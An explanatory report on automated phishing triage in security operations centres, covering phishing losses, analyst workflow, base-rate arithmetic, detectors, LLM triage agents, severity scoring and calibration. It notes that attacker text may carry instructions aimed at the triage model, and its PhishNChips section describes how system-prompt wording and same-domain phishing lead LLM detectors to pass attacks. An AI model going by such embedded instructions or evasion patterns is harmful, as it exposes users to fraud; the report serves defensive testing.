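# Automated phishing detection and response: how predictive triage changes the work of security analysts

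## How a suspicious email reaches a security team, and why the queue overflows

Phishing is fraud in which an attacker sends a message under a false pretext, usually posing as a company or person the recipient trusts, to obtain a password, a payment or access to a computer. Organisations filter incoming mail automatically, but some phishing gets through, so they also ask employees to report suspicious emails. Security staff triage each report, which means they do a first examination to decide whether to close it or pursue it, and how soon. Large organisations can receive more reports than their staff can examine carefully, and most of the reported emails turn out to be harmless. In automated triage, predictive models do part of the examination. They classify each email, order the queue and, in some products, close reports or begin the response.

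### Forms of phishing and what they cost

Phishing emails differ in what the attacker needs the victim to do. In credential theft, the email links to a copy of a sign-in page that sends whatever the victim types to the attacker. Other emails carry an attachment that installs malicious software when the victim opens it. Invoice fraud often needs no link. The email announces a charge from a familiar company and gives a number to ring to cancel it, and the person who answers persuades the caller to hand over card details or control of the computer. An attacker may also impersonate a colleague, such as a finance director who wants a supplier's bank details changed before the end of the day. This kind of email may contain only a polite request, with no link or attachment.

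Business email compromise is fraud aimed at a business's payments, often through a hijacked or imitated email account. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, records $3.05 billion in losses from it in 2025 across 24,768 complaints, or about $123,000 each. Phishing and spoofing drew far more complaints (191,561) but only $215.8 million in losses, or about $1,100 each. Reported losses from all internet crime totaled $20.877 billion.

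Phishing and business email compromise overlap. The FBI gives each complaint a single crime type, so a theft that began with a phished password and ended with a diverted wire transfer may well be counted as business email compromise rather than phishing. The phishing figure is therefore better read as a minimum. The business email compromise figure includes some frauds carried out through phone calls or video meetings, and neither figure includes victims who never filed a complaint.

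### What current phishing emails ask for

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.9 million distinct phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026. The emails came through the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry coalition that collects and validates reports from its members. A large language model, GPT-5.1, labelled each email by its theme, the action it requested and the organisation it impersonated. The model's labels were right at least 98% of the time on a sample of 1,000 emails that two researchers had labelled by hand. But the researchers kept only the labels they agreed on, which probably removed some of the harder cases.

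The emails' themes varied widely. Promotions were the most common (21.3%), followed by invoices (16.2%), account warnings (12.9%) and romance (11.9%). The requested action varied much less, with 73.0% of the emails asking the reader only to follow a link. Link analysis therefore deserves its central place in email defence, but 22.3% of the emails asked for something else, either instead of a click or in addition to one. These other requests differed by theme. Of the emails posing as internal business requests, 60% asked for a reply, and about half of the extortion emails asked for cryptocurrency.

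Invoice emails have moved away from links more than any other type of phishing lure. To measure change over time, Park and colleagues used an older public collection, the Nazario corpus. Among its invoice emails, the share directing the reader to a phone number or messaging app rose from 6.7% in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025, while the share asking for a click fell from 54.1% to 33.6% between 2024 and 2025 alone. In the newer and much larger collection, 59% of invoice emails directed the reader to a phone number or messaging app. The two collections come from different sources, so the gap between 46.9% and 59% may reflect who gathered the emails, but the shift away from links is hard to doubt.

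Phone numbers are harder to check than links. A scanner can open a link in an isolated machine and record what happens, but it cannot do this with a phone number. Lists of known bad numbers do not help much either. The PDF attachments in the study contained 44,344 different numbers, and the ten most frequent appeared in only 10.7% of the PDFs that had a number.

Often the phone number is not in the email's own text. About 139,000 of the emails carried a PDF, and in 79.0% of those, the requested action appeared in the PDF but not in the message text. The body might hold only the recipient's name. A detector that reads only the subject and body, or an analyst working from a text preview, would have almost nothing to judge. Nearly two-thirds of the PDFs combined an invoice, a request to call or message, and the name of a private company, most often PayPal, so a detector can look for that combination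 even when the number is new.

If the mail program has added an email's invitation to the employee's calendar, deleting the email may leave the lure in place, and whoever cleans up has to look there too. Of the invitations with a phone number, 97.8% repeated one from the message text, and 38.0% of all the invitations paired a number in the event description with a pop-up reminder, most commonly set for ten minutes before the event.

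These percentages describe confirmed phishing from many organisations. The queue at any one company is different because it holds what that company's own filter let through, plus a great deal of harmless mail. The number of messages is also a poor measure of harm. Internal business requests made up 0.2% of the collection, but the business payment fraud they resemble accounts for the $3.05 billion in the FBI's figures.

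### The security operations centre

Phishing reports go to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. The same people also handle warnings from laptops, servers, sign-in systems and network equipment.

Many SOCs divide the work into tiers. Tier-one analysts triage the queue, closing what is harmless and passing the rest up. Tier-two analysts investigate those incidents to determine how far the attacker got, which accounts and machines are affected, and how to contain the damage. Tier-three analysts take the hardest cases and search for intruders who have not triggered an alert. Small organisations may have one person do all of this, or pay an outside firm.

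Reported emails usually go to tier one. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, observes that junior analysts spend more of their working day on them than senior colleagues do. This division of work is a sensible use of expensive staff, but if a junior analyst wrongly closes a report, nobody at tier two will see it unless the attack shows up some other way.

### One report, worked by hand

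Suppose an employee in accounts receives an email that appears to come from the company's cloud storage provider. It says her files will be deleted tomorrow unless she signs in. The mail filter had checked the sender, wording and link against known signs of phishing, but the attacker registered the domain only last week and nobody had reported it, so the filter delivered the message. The employee finds the tone odd and presses the report button. In Microsoft's Defender, a widely used security product, that click can raise an alert in the SOC's incident queue, where it waits for an analyst.

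The analyst starts with the header, technical data that mail programs normally hide. It lists the servers that handled the message and the results of checks on whether the sending domain authorised it. A failed check is suspicious, but a pass is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because attackers can authorise mail from domains they own, and mail from a hijacked account passes because the account is real. The header also contains the Message-ID, which investigators following Microsoft's phishing playbook extract at the start because they need it to trace the message through the mail system.

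The analyst next opens the link and any attachments in a sandbox, an isolated machine where hostile code can do no damage, to see what they do. In this case, the link leads to a convincing copy of the storage provider's sign-in page on an unrelated domain. Sometimes the page is blank, or shows harmless content to visitors from a security company's IP address, and the analyst must try again from a different one.

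The analyst searches for other recipients to help reach a verdict and to gauge the scale of the clean-up. The same warning in forty unrelated mailboxes looks less like ordinary business. A trace on the Message-ID shows who received that message and whether the filter delivered, blocked or quarantined it. Attackers vary their messages, so the analyst also searches by sender, subject and link.

In this case the verdict is malicious, so the analyst removes every copy, blocks the sender and the domain, and finds out who opened the message, who clicked and who typed in a password. For users who typed in a password, Microsoft's playbook calls for the team to search the sign-in records for unfamiliar access and look for any outside applications that the attacker may have persuaded the user to authorise. The team also resets the account and revokes its active sessions, because an intruder who is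 already signed in may stay signed in after a password change. Mailbox rules need checking too, since a rule that forwards mail keeps working after the attacker has lost the password. Where several people are affected, Microsoft advises starting with privileged users, whose accounts have the most access.

Last, the analyst writes back to the employee. This step is easy to skip on a busy day, but people who never hear back have little reason to report the next suspicious email.

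### Where the time goes, and what delay costs

Most reports never reach the stage of email removal or account checks. Analysts spend most of their time on the early steps, which they repeat for every report: opening the header, running the link, looking up the sender and searching for other copies, often in separate tools. Harmless reports can be slow to check. An analyst can spot a crude fake sign-in page in seconds, but may need several lookups and a call to the finance department to clear a genuine email from a payroll supplier that nobody in the SOC has heard of.

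A delay in reviewing a report gives the attacker more time. The employee who reported the email may be safe, but a colleague who received the same email may have entered a password before it was reported. The attacker can then read the colleague's mail, set up forwarding, and write to customers from a real account that they have reason to trust. Evidence can also expire before an analyst looks for it. Microsoft keeps sign-in and audit logs in Entra, its identity service, for 30 or 90 days depending on the licence, unless the organisation exports them.

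The FBI urges victims who have sent money to contact their bank immediately and ask for a recall. In 2025 the bureau started 3,900 attempts to freeze stolen funds totaling $1.16 billion and secured $679 million, or 58%. These figures include fraud that did not involve email, and the FBI does not break them down by how quickly victims came forward, so they don't show how much money an hour's delay costs. A prompt complaint can also protect other victims. In March 2025 a home buyer in Missouri received false wire instructions for more than $1.3 million, and after the complaint the FBI had the receiving account frozen. When a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account a month later, the freeze led the receiving bank to query the transfer, and the sending bank recalled it. Inside a company, the first report of a suspicious email can likewise protect everyone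 else who received it, if somebody reads the report in time.

### Why a low base rate is expensive

The base rate is the share of reported emails that are malicious. Bono reports a base rate of 11.88% in a random sample from Microsoft's live operations and says that large enterprises can receive hundreds or thousands of reports a week. The sample had only 93 emails, 11 of them malicious, so with sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 20%, and even at 20%, four in five reports would be harmless. The sample also comes from a single technology company, whose staff may report more freely or more shrewdly than staff elsewhere.

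Suppose 119 of 1,000 reports are malicious, and the analyst or model judging them catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones.

| | In fact malicious | In fact harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged malicious | 107 | 88 (false alarms) | 195 |
| Judged harmless | 12 (misses) | 793 | 805 |
| Total | 119 | 881 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of malicious messages that the judge catches, 107 of 119, or 90%. Precision is the share of messages judged malicious that are malicious, 107 of 195, or 55%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to 0.68. It is high only when both are high. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 90% in the table, but it is a poor guide here because a judge who called every report harmless would score 88% while catching no malicious messages.

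Precision depends on the base rate as well as the judge's skill. With recall r, a false-alarm rate f among harmless messages and a base rate b, precision equals rb ÷ (rb + f(1 − b)). If r is 90% and f is 10%, precision is 90% when half the reports are malicious, 55% at the rate in the table, and 16% when one in fifty is malicious.

Published precision scores can be misleading when the test set contains a larger share of phishing than a real queue does. *JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared four commercial and open models on 1,500 emails, 49% of them phishing. The best model reached 98% recall and 71% precision, which implies that it flagged about 38% of the legitimate emails. If those error rates carried over to a queue where 11.88% of emails are phishing, its precision would fall to about 26%, and analysts would open nearly three false alarms for every real attack.

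The same calculation applies to manual review, but each report takes more work. If an analyst needs ten minutes per report, a figure chosen only for illustration, a thousand reports take 167 hours, or a little more than four weeks of full-time work. Harmless mail takes up 147 of those hours. If the analyst misses nothing, finding each malicious message takes about 84 minutes of work on average, or between 50 minutes and two and a half hours across the plausible range of base rates.

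If a team has enough staff to examine 800 reports a week but receives 1,000, its backlog grows by 200 each week. After four weeks, 800 reports are waiting, and if the team works in order of arrival, a new report waits a full week before anyone examines it. About 95 of the reports ahead of it are malicious, but the team can't tell which ones until an analyst opens them.

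## Judging the message: how models decide whether an email is phishing

A model can judge a reported email in about a second, using much the same evidence as an analyst would: where the message came from, what it contains and links to, and whether the recipient usually gets mail like it. Attackers can fake or avoid all of these signs, though the cost varies widely. A sign that costs ten dollars to fake can still separate phishing from ordinary mail almost perfectly in a test, so some published results look better than they are.

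### Sender checks and reputation

Email's original design lets a sender put any address in the From line, and three standards now limit this. Under the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the owner of a domain publishes a list of servers that may send its mail. Under DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server adds a cryptographic signature. DMARC requires the domain in the From line to match a domain that passed either SPF or DKIM, and it lets the domain's owner publish what receivers should do with mail that fails.

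A legitimate email can fail an authentication check. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of SPF settings, notes that forwarding causes problems for SPF. A forwarded message arrives from a server that the original domain never listed, and mailing lists forward every message.

Passing authentication does not prove that a domain's owner is honest. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, moved DMARC onto its formal standards track in May 2026, according to *IETF publishes updated DMARC specification* (2026), but the protocol's scope is still narrow. *DMARCbis* (2024), an IETF draft of the new version, covers only forgeries of an exact domain. It does not cover lookalike domains or false display names, such as "PayPal Support", which a mail program shows beside or instead of the address. The final text, RFC 9989, includes a section on display-name attacks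 in its security considerations.

*PiMRef* (Liu, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) found a forged sender address in only 10% of the phishing emails in PhishPot, a public collection.

Reputation services cover part of the gap by recording which domains and links have been linked to malicious activity before. VirusTotal, for example, collects results from dozens of scanning engines. A domain that an attacker registered last week has no record, and a poorly designed system may treat it as safe for that reason. The registration date is more useful in that case, because an established storage provider has no reason to send email from a week-old domain. Neither reputation nor age helps when the attacker hosts the page on Google Forms or another reputable service.

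### Links and brand comparison

Opening the link in an isolated browser shows what the victim would have seen, provided the attacker's server sends the scanner the same page. *TraceScope* (Zhang, Reber and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that opens links and works through the pages as a user would. For two weeks, email security analysts sent it suspicious links from their daily queue. Of the 71 links that were still live, 18 (about a quarter) returned an error to a standard automated browser but opened normally for people, so a scanner that took the error to mean a dead page would have dismissed those links.

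Once the page has loaded, many tools compare it with the brand it imitates. They find a logo, look up the brand's real domain and flag the page if the address differs. This can catch a copied sign-in page that nobody has reported yet. When Zhang and colleagues ran three such tools on 708 live pages, 241 of them phishing, the best caught 25% of the phishing pages. TraceScope caught 78%, with 94% precision. The comparison tools received only a snapshot of the landing page, so the test partly measured access. Access doesn't explain the whole gap, because in the trial with analysts, on the 53 links that every tool could open, TraceScope caught 68% of the phishing and the best comparison tool caught 15%.

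In a hand-sorted part of the larger test, TraceScope caught nine of the 16 pages without a recognisable logo, while the best comparison tool caught two. Neither TraceScope nor the comparison tools caught more than two of the 12 pages behind a CAPTCHA or a similar barrier. On one page that asked for the sum of 7 and 7, TraceScope's model wrongly typed 77.

The same comparison works on the email itself. PiMRef, a detector built by Liu and colleagues, uses a small language model to mark the words in which the sender claims an identity. It matches those words to a list of organisations and their official domains, tolerating misspellings such as "payppall". PiMRef flags the email if the sender's domain isn't one of the claimed organisation's official domains and the email contains a request to do something. It would flag the storage warning from the earlier example because the sender claims to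 be the provider, uses a domain the provider doesn't own and asks the employee to sign in.

PiMRef caught 91% to 93% of the phishing in two standard collections, with false alarms on 0.81% of legitimate mail. It caught 86% of 14,672 phishing emails that a language model had tailored to real people's public profiles, and 80.5% to 87.1% of phishing gathered from live accounts and traps. Because the method compares the sender's claimed identity with the sender's domain, it cannot catch messages that claim no identity, such as "Hi, are you available?", or messages sent from a hijacked account, where the domain is correct.

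### Attachments, wording and past mail

A detector has to read attachments as well as run them. Running attachments in a sandbox can expose those that install malicious software, but a PDF invoice with a fraudulent phone number does nothing when it opens. Liu and colleagues render the message and common attachments as pages, then use character recognition to read the text. This also removes the invisible characters that attackers insert between letters to confuse text filters.

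A text classifier learns from labelled emails which wording is associated with phishing, and many classifiers add structural features such as the number of links. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) reports that combining text and structure generally gave the best results in tests on synthetic company emails. Additional warning signs made phishing easier to detect, but also made legitimate emails more likely to be mistaken for it. This is a problem for sorting reported emails, because employees report much of the harmless mail after noticing a warning sign.

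Wording is also becoming weaker evidence of phishing. Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) found in *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* that phishing emails written by language models shared more vocabulary with legitimate mail than older phishing emails did.

Comparing a message with the sender's past mail is often the best available way to detect a hijacked account. If a supplier has written every month for three years and suddenly sends new bank details at midnight, the change is suspicious even if the message passes every sender check.

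Information from outside the email helps models recognize harmless mail. In *User-Centric Phishing Detection*, Al Barwani, Amara Korba and Anwar (2026) gave four language models the five most similar legitimate emails from the user's history, together with reputation data on the sender and links. With this information, the best model, Llama 4 Scout, wrongly flagged 4% of legitimate emails instead of 12%, and still caught 98% of the phishing. The test had only 250 legitimate emails, so the improvement was about 20 messages, and the results don't separate the effect of past mail from that of reputation. The phishing emails came from public collections and security feeds, so they probably looked less like the users' own mail than a message from a supplier's hijacked account would.

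Behaviour-based filters have no earlier messages to compare with a sender's first email. The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) describes an attacker who wrote to more than 30 estate agents at one company, each time from a different account and about a different property. Each conversation ended with an invitation to a video meeting. In one thread, the link was a genuine google.com redirect that passed reputation checks and led to an unrelated site. The report comes from Proofpoint, which sells an alternative to behaviour-based filtering, but any business that depends on mail from strangers faces this problem.

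### Inside a triage agent

A triage agent gathers these kinds of evidence in turn and uses a language model to weigh them. Products differ in the details, but the storage warning would go through roughly the following steps.

The employee's report starts the agent, which separates the message into header, text, links and attachments. The agent then has to pick out the main link. TraceScope is designed to render the email as a harmless image and have a model that can read images find the button a victim would press, ignoring the unsubscribe and privacy links. Zhang and colleagues started their tests from the links, so they did not measure how well this step works.

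The agent then looks up the results of the sender checks, the reputation of each domain and, if it has access, similar past mail. The survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes APOLLO, a system that adds VirusTotal results and the domain's location before a language model processes the email.

The agent then opens the link. TraceScope visits the page as an invented person with a made-up password and card number, while a separate process records the screen and the network traffic. A second model judges the page from the recording alone, using a checklist of seven to 14 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour. For each technique, it must cite the item in the recording that supports its finding. An analyst can therefore repeat the judgement after the attacker has taken the page down.

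In the last step, the model combines the findings into a verdict and explains it. Al Barwani and colleagues require the output to follow a fixed format, with a verdict, a score from 0 to 10, the persuasion tactics in the email, recommended actions and a brief explanation. The score can be read as a probability only if someone has checked its calibration. The model also reads the attacker's text, which may include instructions to the model.

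Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent works similarly, according to the company's blog post *Announcing Public Preview* (cristinadagamah, 2025). It analyses the text and links, runs attachments in a sandbox, and gives a verdict with a plain-language reason and a diagram of its steps. An analyst who disagrees can change the verdict and explain why, and the agent uses the explanation in later decisions. The post gives no error rates, but it reports that triage typically finishes within 15 minutes of detection.

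A written reason is most useful when it contains facts an analyst can check, such as "The domain is eight days old," which takes seconds to confirm. A reason like "The message appears consistent with normal business communication" only restates the verdict.

### Speed, cost and weaknesses

Detectors differ far more in cost than in accuracy, mainly because some read a few fields and others operate a browser.

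| Detector | What it examines | Time per item | Cost per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiMRef (Liu and colleagues) | Claimed identity, sender domain, request | 0.05 seconds (median) | Not reported |
| Decision-only model (Malik and colleagues) | Sender, subject, five summary fields | 0.58 seconds | $0.015 |
| Three language models (Malik and colleagues) | The same fields | 1.04 to 1.31 seconds | $0.03 to $0.10 |
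| TraceScope (Zhang and colleagues) | The live page behind a link | Up to 60 seconds of browsing, then analysis | About $240 at the median |

The decision-only model, Jev 1.13, returns a label and a confidence value but no explanation. It was the most accurate, fastest and cheapest of the four systems that Malik and colleagues tested. All four received fields such as a spelling-error count and an urgency score instead of the email's body. The fields came from a public dataset that does not document how its labels were assigned. Precision ranged from 65% to 71%, which may reflect those fields as much as the models.

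At these prices, running a language model costs little compared with its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues put a two-minute manual review at $1.33, assuming a wage of $40 an hour. One false alarm therefore costs as much as running the most expensive of the three language models on about 13,000 emails. The browser, however, costs $240 per thousand links, so it makes sense to run the cheap checks on every report and open the page only when they are inconclusive. Malik and colleagues suggest a similar sequence, with a language model as the second stage, but did not test it.

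Conventional classifiers remain useful for the first pass. Eskandarian and colleagues built one with 4.5 million parameters, far fewer than a large language model, that runs on ordinary hardware, so mail need not leave the company. Its F1 score was within 1 to 2.5 points of those of much larger models, and it ran 80% to 95% faster. But a classifier like this needs labelled training data, reflects the mix of phishing in that data, and cannot explain its decisions in words.

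Language models can detect phishing without special training and give reasons for their verdicts, but their error rates vary with factors that have little to do with phishing, such as the email's language. Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, translated a set of emails from English into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. Claude Sonnet 4's false-alarm rate rose from 2.4% to an average of 24.1%, and GPT-4o's from 10.0% to 13.7%. Newer models may do better, but a company with offices in several countries should measure error rates separately for each language.

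### Why accuracy on a balanced test says little about a queue

Hasan and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with the same instructions on two sets of emails with different shares of phishing. On 2,000 emails, half of them phishing, it classified 95% correctly. On 200 emails, a tenth of them phishing, its precision was 58%, so about four in ten of the emails it flagged were legitimate. This doesn't necessarily mean the model performed worse, because precision falls as phishing becomes rarer. The second set had only 20 phishing emails, and some of the reported recall figures, such as 97.5%, are impossible in a single pass over that many, so the results are more reliable for the direction of the change than for its size.

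Balanced tests are still common. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a dataset for testing phishing-website detectors, lists well-known systems whose test sets were half phishing. These include Phishpedia, one of the three brand-comparison tools in the TraceScope study.

Buyers also can't tell from a single accuracy figure which kinds of mistakes a model makes. On a test with equal numbers of phishing and harmless emails, a model with 95% accuracy could have caught all the phishing but flagged 10% of the harmless mail, or missed 10% of the phishing but raised no false alarms. In a queue of 1,000 reported emails, 119 of them malicious, the first model would give analysts about 88 false alarms, and the second would miss about 12 attacks.

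Correcting for the base rate is simple arithmetic once the recall and the false-alarm rate are known. The false-alarm rate is harder to establish because it depends on which harmless emails are in the test. Receipts and newsletters from a public dataset are probably easier to recognize as harmless than a payroll notice that an employee found suspicious enough to report.

### PhishNChips: the same model under different instructions

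The operator of a language model writes standing instructions, called a system prompt, which the model receives with every email. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested how much these instructions affect the model's decisions. The benchmark, PhishNChips, ran 11 models with 10 sets of instructions on 2,000 synthetic emails, for a total of 220,000 evaluations. In each evaluation, the model had to decide whether to follow the email's link or block it.

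Half of the emails were phishing. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the text around real malicious links from public feeds, and Litvak favoured links on services that models tend to classify as safe, such as Google Docs and GitHub Pages. The legitimate half consisted of receipts, meeting invitations, shipping notices and similar messages, without urgent language or requests for passwords. The models tested were mostly fast, inexpensive ones of the kind a company might run on all its mail.

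Six of the sets gave the model a general attitude to its work. These are the averages across the 11 models:

| Instructions | Phishing let through | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Put security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balance safety and productivity | 30% | 30% |
| Treat workplace sharing as routine | 37% | 32% |
| Be helpful, avoid restrictions | 40% | 36% |
| Task description only | 43% | 23% |
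| Put efficiency first | 55% | 26% |

The results in every row would be unacceptable in a phishing detector. Individual models varied even more than the averages. GPT-4o-mini let through under 1% of the phishing when its instructions put security first, and 97% when they told it to act for a busy executive and not waste time on excessive verification. An operator could easily write the second set of instructions without realizing that they affect security.

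Three further sets directed the model to specific evidence. Two relied on whether the sender's domain matched the link's domain, a good test for crude phishing, where a free email account often links to an unrelated site. GPT-4o-mini reached 93.7% recall with 3.8% false alarms using one of these two. Grok 4.1 Fast reached 96.7% recall with 5.0% false alarms using the third set, which was more aggressive.

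Specific instructions can make a strong model miss more phishing emails but raise far fewer false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.5's recall fell from 96.9% under general instructions to 90.2% under its best specific ones, while its false alarm rate fell from 70% to under 5%. Litvak describes a paradox in which specific instructions make strong models worse, but "worse" seems wrong in this case because most security teams would gladly accept that exchange.

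The more serious problem appeared in 73 phishing emails whose link and sending address used the same domain, which an attacker can register for about $10 a year. Under the two domain-matching instruction sets, average recall fell from 85% and 92% on the other phishing emails to 43% and 47% on these. GPT-4o-mini's recall fell from 98.7% to 30.1%. Its overall recall was still 93.7% because these emails make up only 7.3% of the phishing in the benchmark. If half of the phishing emails used matching domains, the same model with the same instructions would catch about 64%.

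Litvak searched 281 of the longer responses in which a model had passed one of these emails. In 98% of them, the model cited the matching domains or the absence of a mismatch as a sign of legitimacy. In one, Grok identified a strange link path but wrote that it "does not override domain consistency". The model had followed its instructions, and an analyst skimming the explanation would have found it sensible.

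Domain matching also fails on legitimate mail. In the benchmark, 98.4% of legitimate messages had matching domains, but in practice colleagues routinely send links to Zoom, Google Docs and supplier portals. On an extra set of 100 legitimate emails with mismatched domains, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% and Grok blocked 89%. If three in ten harmless reports had mismatched domains, GPT-4o-mini's false-alarm rate would rise from 3.8% to nearly 25%. At the base rate of 11.88% that Bono measured, its precision would fall from 77% to about 35%.

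To repair the damage, the tenth set of instructions allowed the model to block a message with matching domains if something else looked wrong. GPT-4o-mini's recall on the 73 emails rose to 76.7%, and its false alarms rose to a tolerable 8.2%. With the same instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 67.6% of legitimate mail. Litvak then retested three models on the ten hardest emails, and two of them let nine through. All three models had already missed these emails under the same instructions, so the retest mainly shows that the failures repeat.

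The benchmark's exact percentages will not carry over to a working analyst's queue. A language model wrote all of the emails, half of which were phishing, and the detectors saw no sender checks, past correspondence or page behind the link. With only 73 domain-matched emails, the result for any one model is uncertain by 10 to 12 percentage points, and companies have released stronger models since March 2026. The size of the swing is harder to dismiss, because only the instructions changed, not the model or the emails.

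### Choosing evidence and changing instructions

Combining several signals helps only if an attacker has to defeat them separately. An attacker who buys one domain can pass SPF, pass DKIM and include a link that matches the sender's domain, so these shouldn't count as three independent signs that a message is safe. The attacker would have to do different work to fake each of the domain's age, the recipient's past mail and the behaviour of the page. A team choosing between detectors could ask, for each signal, what an attacker would have to buy or break into to pass it.

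Models also need facts that the email does not contain. In the PhishNChips retest, GPT-4o-mini called an attacker's domain "established", apparently because the name sounded plausible. A registration lookup would have shown when the domain was registered. Litvak recommends such lookups but did not test them. The closest evidence comes from Al Barwani and colleagues, who found fewer false alarms when they supplied past mail and reputation data. An old domain can still be dangerous, since attackers also break into established websites. When the outside facts and the model's reading of the text disagree, it makes sense to send the report to an analyst, regardless of what evidence the team requires before closing one.

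Any change to the instructions, even one sentence added to make the explanations friendlier, produces a different detector. The new version should be tested on a fixed set of the team's own past reports before it is used, and the test should be repeated when the supplier replaces the model or when analysts' feedback starts to influence verdicts. The set needs phishing with matching domains and legitimate mail with mismatched ones, with separate results for each group, because an overall average can hide a sharp drop in accuracy on either. It also needs enough emails of each kind, because with a dozen domain-matched phishing emails, a team could not reliably tell a detector that catches 60% of them from one that catches 85%.

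## Putting the queue in order: probability, severity and cost

Once a model has assessed the week's reported messages, the team still has to decide which to open first. A good order depends on how likely each message is to be malicious, how much harm it could do, and how long an analyst needs to deal with it. Sorting by likelihood alone can put a crude gift-card scam that nobody answered ahead of a less certain email that is about to divert a supplier's payment.

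### Verdict and severity

The verdict is a judgement about whether a message is malicious. Severity is how much harm a malicious message could do if nobody acts, and most of the facts that determine it are not in the email. If the employee who received the fake storage warning reported it without clicking, she has lost nothing. A click raises the severity, and entering a password raises it much further, because the attacker may already be signed in. The recipient's access matters too, since an attacker can do more with the account of someone who approves payments than with an intern's. Severity also rises with the number of recipients, because each of them may fall for the message. An attack still under way is more urgent than one that has ended, because a quick response can still prevent some of the loss.

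To score severity, a system needs click logs, sign-in records and an up-to-date list of each user's permissions. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a review of 87 core studies, concludes that organisations without this kind of information are unlikely to gain much from advanced ranking models.

There is much less public evidence on severity scoring than on verdicts, and the results are worse. Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*, gave eight language models 178 security alerts from a simulated company network and asked for both a verdict and one of four priority levels. The best F1 score was 86% for verdicts and 32% for priorities, averaged equally over the four levels. Because 136 of the alerts were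 low priority, rating every alert "low" would have been right 76% of the time, but no model was right more than 50% of the time. Most of the errors rated alerts as more serious than they were. GPT-4o mini caught 25 of the 30 high or critical alerts, but nearly three-quarters of the alerts it placed in those two levels belonged in lower ones.

The test was hard on the models, which were older and general-purpose. They received one short instruction and saw each alert with no record of what happened before or after it. A human analyst would also struggle to judge severity that way. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, trained models on alerts already labelled with one of four risk levels and reached 94.2% accuracy. The two studies used different data, so the difference in accuracy doesn't measure the value of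 training, and neither used emails reported by employees.

### When a report is worth acting on

Suppose a model gives a probability p that a message is malicious. Treating a harmless message as malicious costs C_false, and treating a malicious one as harmless costs C_miss. If the team acts, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false, because acting is a mistake only when the message is harmless. If the team does nothing, its expected cost is p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to:

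p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm, the team should act on any message whose probability of being phishing is above 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2. If it costs 99 times as much, the threshold is 0.01. The common default of 0.5 is right only when the two mistakes cost the same.

The threshold also depends on the action. Deleting a genuine contract from 400 mailboxes does more damage than holding it in quarantine for an hour, so deletion needs a higher probability. Opening a report takes the analyst's time whether or not the message is malicious, so it is worthwhile when p exceeds the cost of opening divided by C_miss, assuming the analyst then reaches the right verdict. If ten minutes of work costs $7 and the average miss costs $1,000, the threshold is 0.7%.

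Some triage agents have written instructions that reflect the different consequences of wrongly closing and wrongly escalating an alert. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), the model is instructed that closing an alert may mean no human ever looks at it. It may close one only if there is a positive explanation of why the activity is harmless or if the alert contains no sign of an attack. Finding no other suspicious events is not enough. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of several cooperating agents that escalates an alert if any one of its checks results in escalation. Its F1 score on alerts that needed action was 0.78, against 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools, but it took 152 seconds per alert instead of 45. The test did not separate the effect of the escalation rule from that of dividing up the work, and some of the researchers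 work for a security vendor.

Written instructions like these make a model more cautious, but the operator can't tell by how much without measuring the results. "When in doubt, escalate" could amount to a threshold of 0.2 or 0.02.

### Checking the probabilities

A threshold of 0.2 makes sense only if about one in five emails that the model scores at 0.2 are phishing. This agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies is called calibration.

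The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability that a message is malicious, and y is 1 if it is malicious and 0 if it is harmless. For a prediction of 0.9, the squared error is 0.01 if the message is malicious and 0.81 if it is harmless. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into probability bands, usually ten. It is the average gap between each band's mean predicted probability and the share of its messages that were malicious, weighted by the number of messages in each band. If the messages in one band have an average predicted probability of 0.85 but only 60% are malicious, the gap is 0.25. Lower values are better on both measures.

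A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. A model that gave every report in a queue a probability equal to the base rate would have an ECE of zero, but it couldn't rank the reports. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns of a similar way to game ECE. The Brier score is harder to game because, as *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) explains, it also penalises a model for failing to separate right answers from wrong ones. But the score also varies with the base rate. Predicting the base rate for every message scores 0.25 when half the messages are malicious and 0.105 when 11.9% are, so Brier scores from queues with different base rates aren't comparable.

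Malik and colleagues reported both measures in their comparison of four detectors on 1,500 emails:

| Model | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 0.170 | 0.159 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.176 | 0.162 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.201 | 0.183 |
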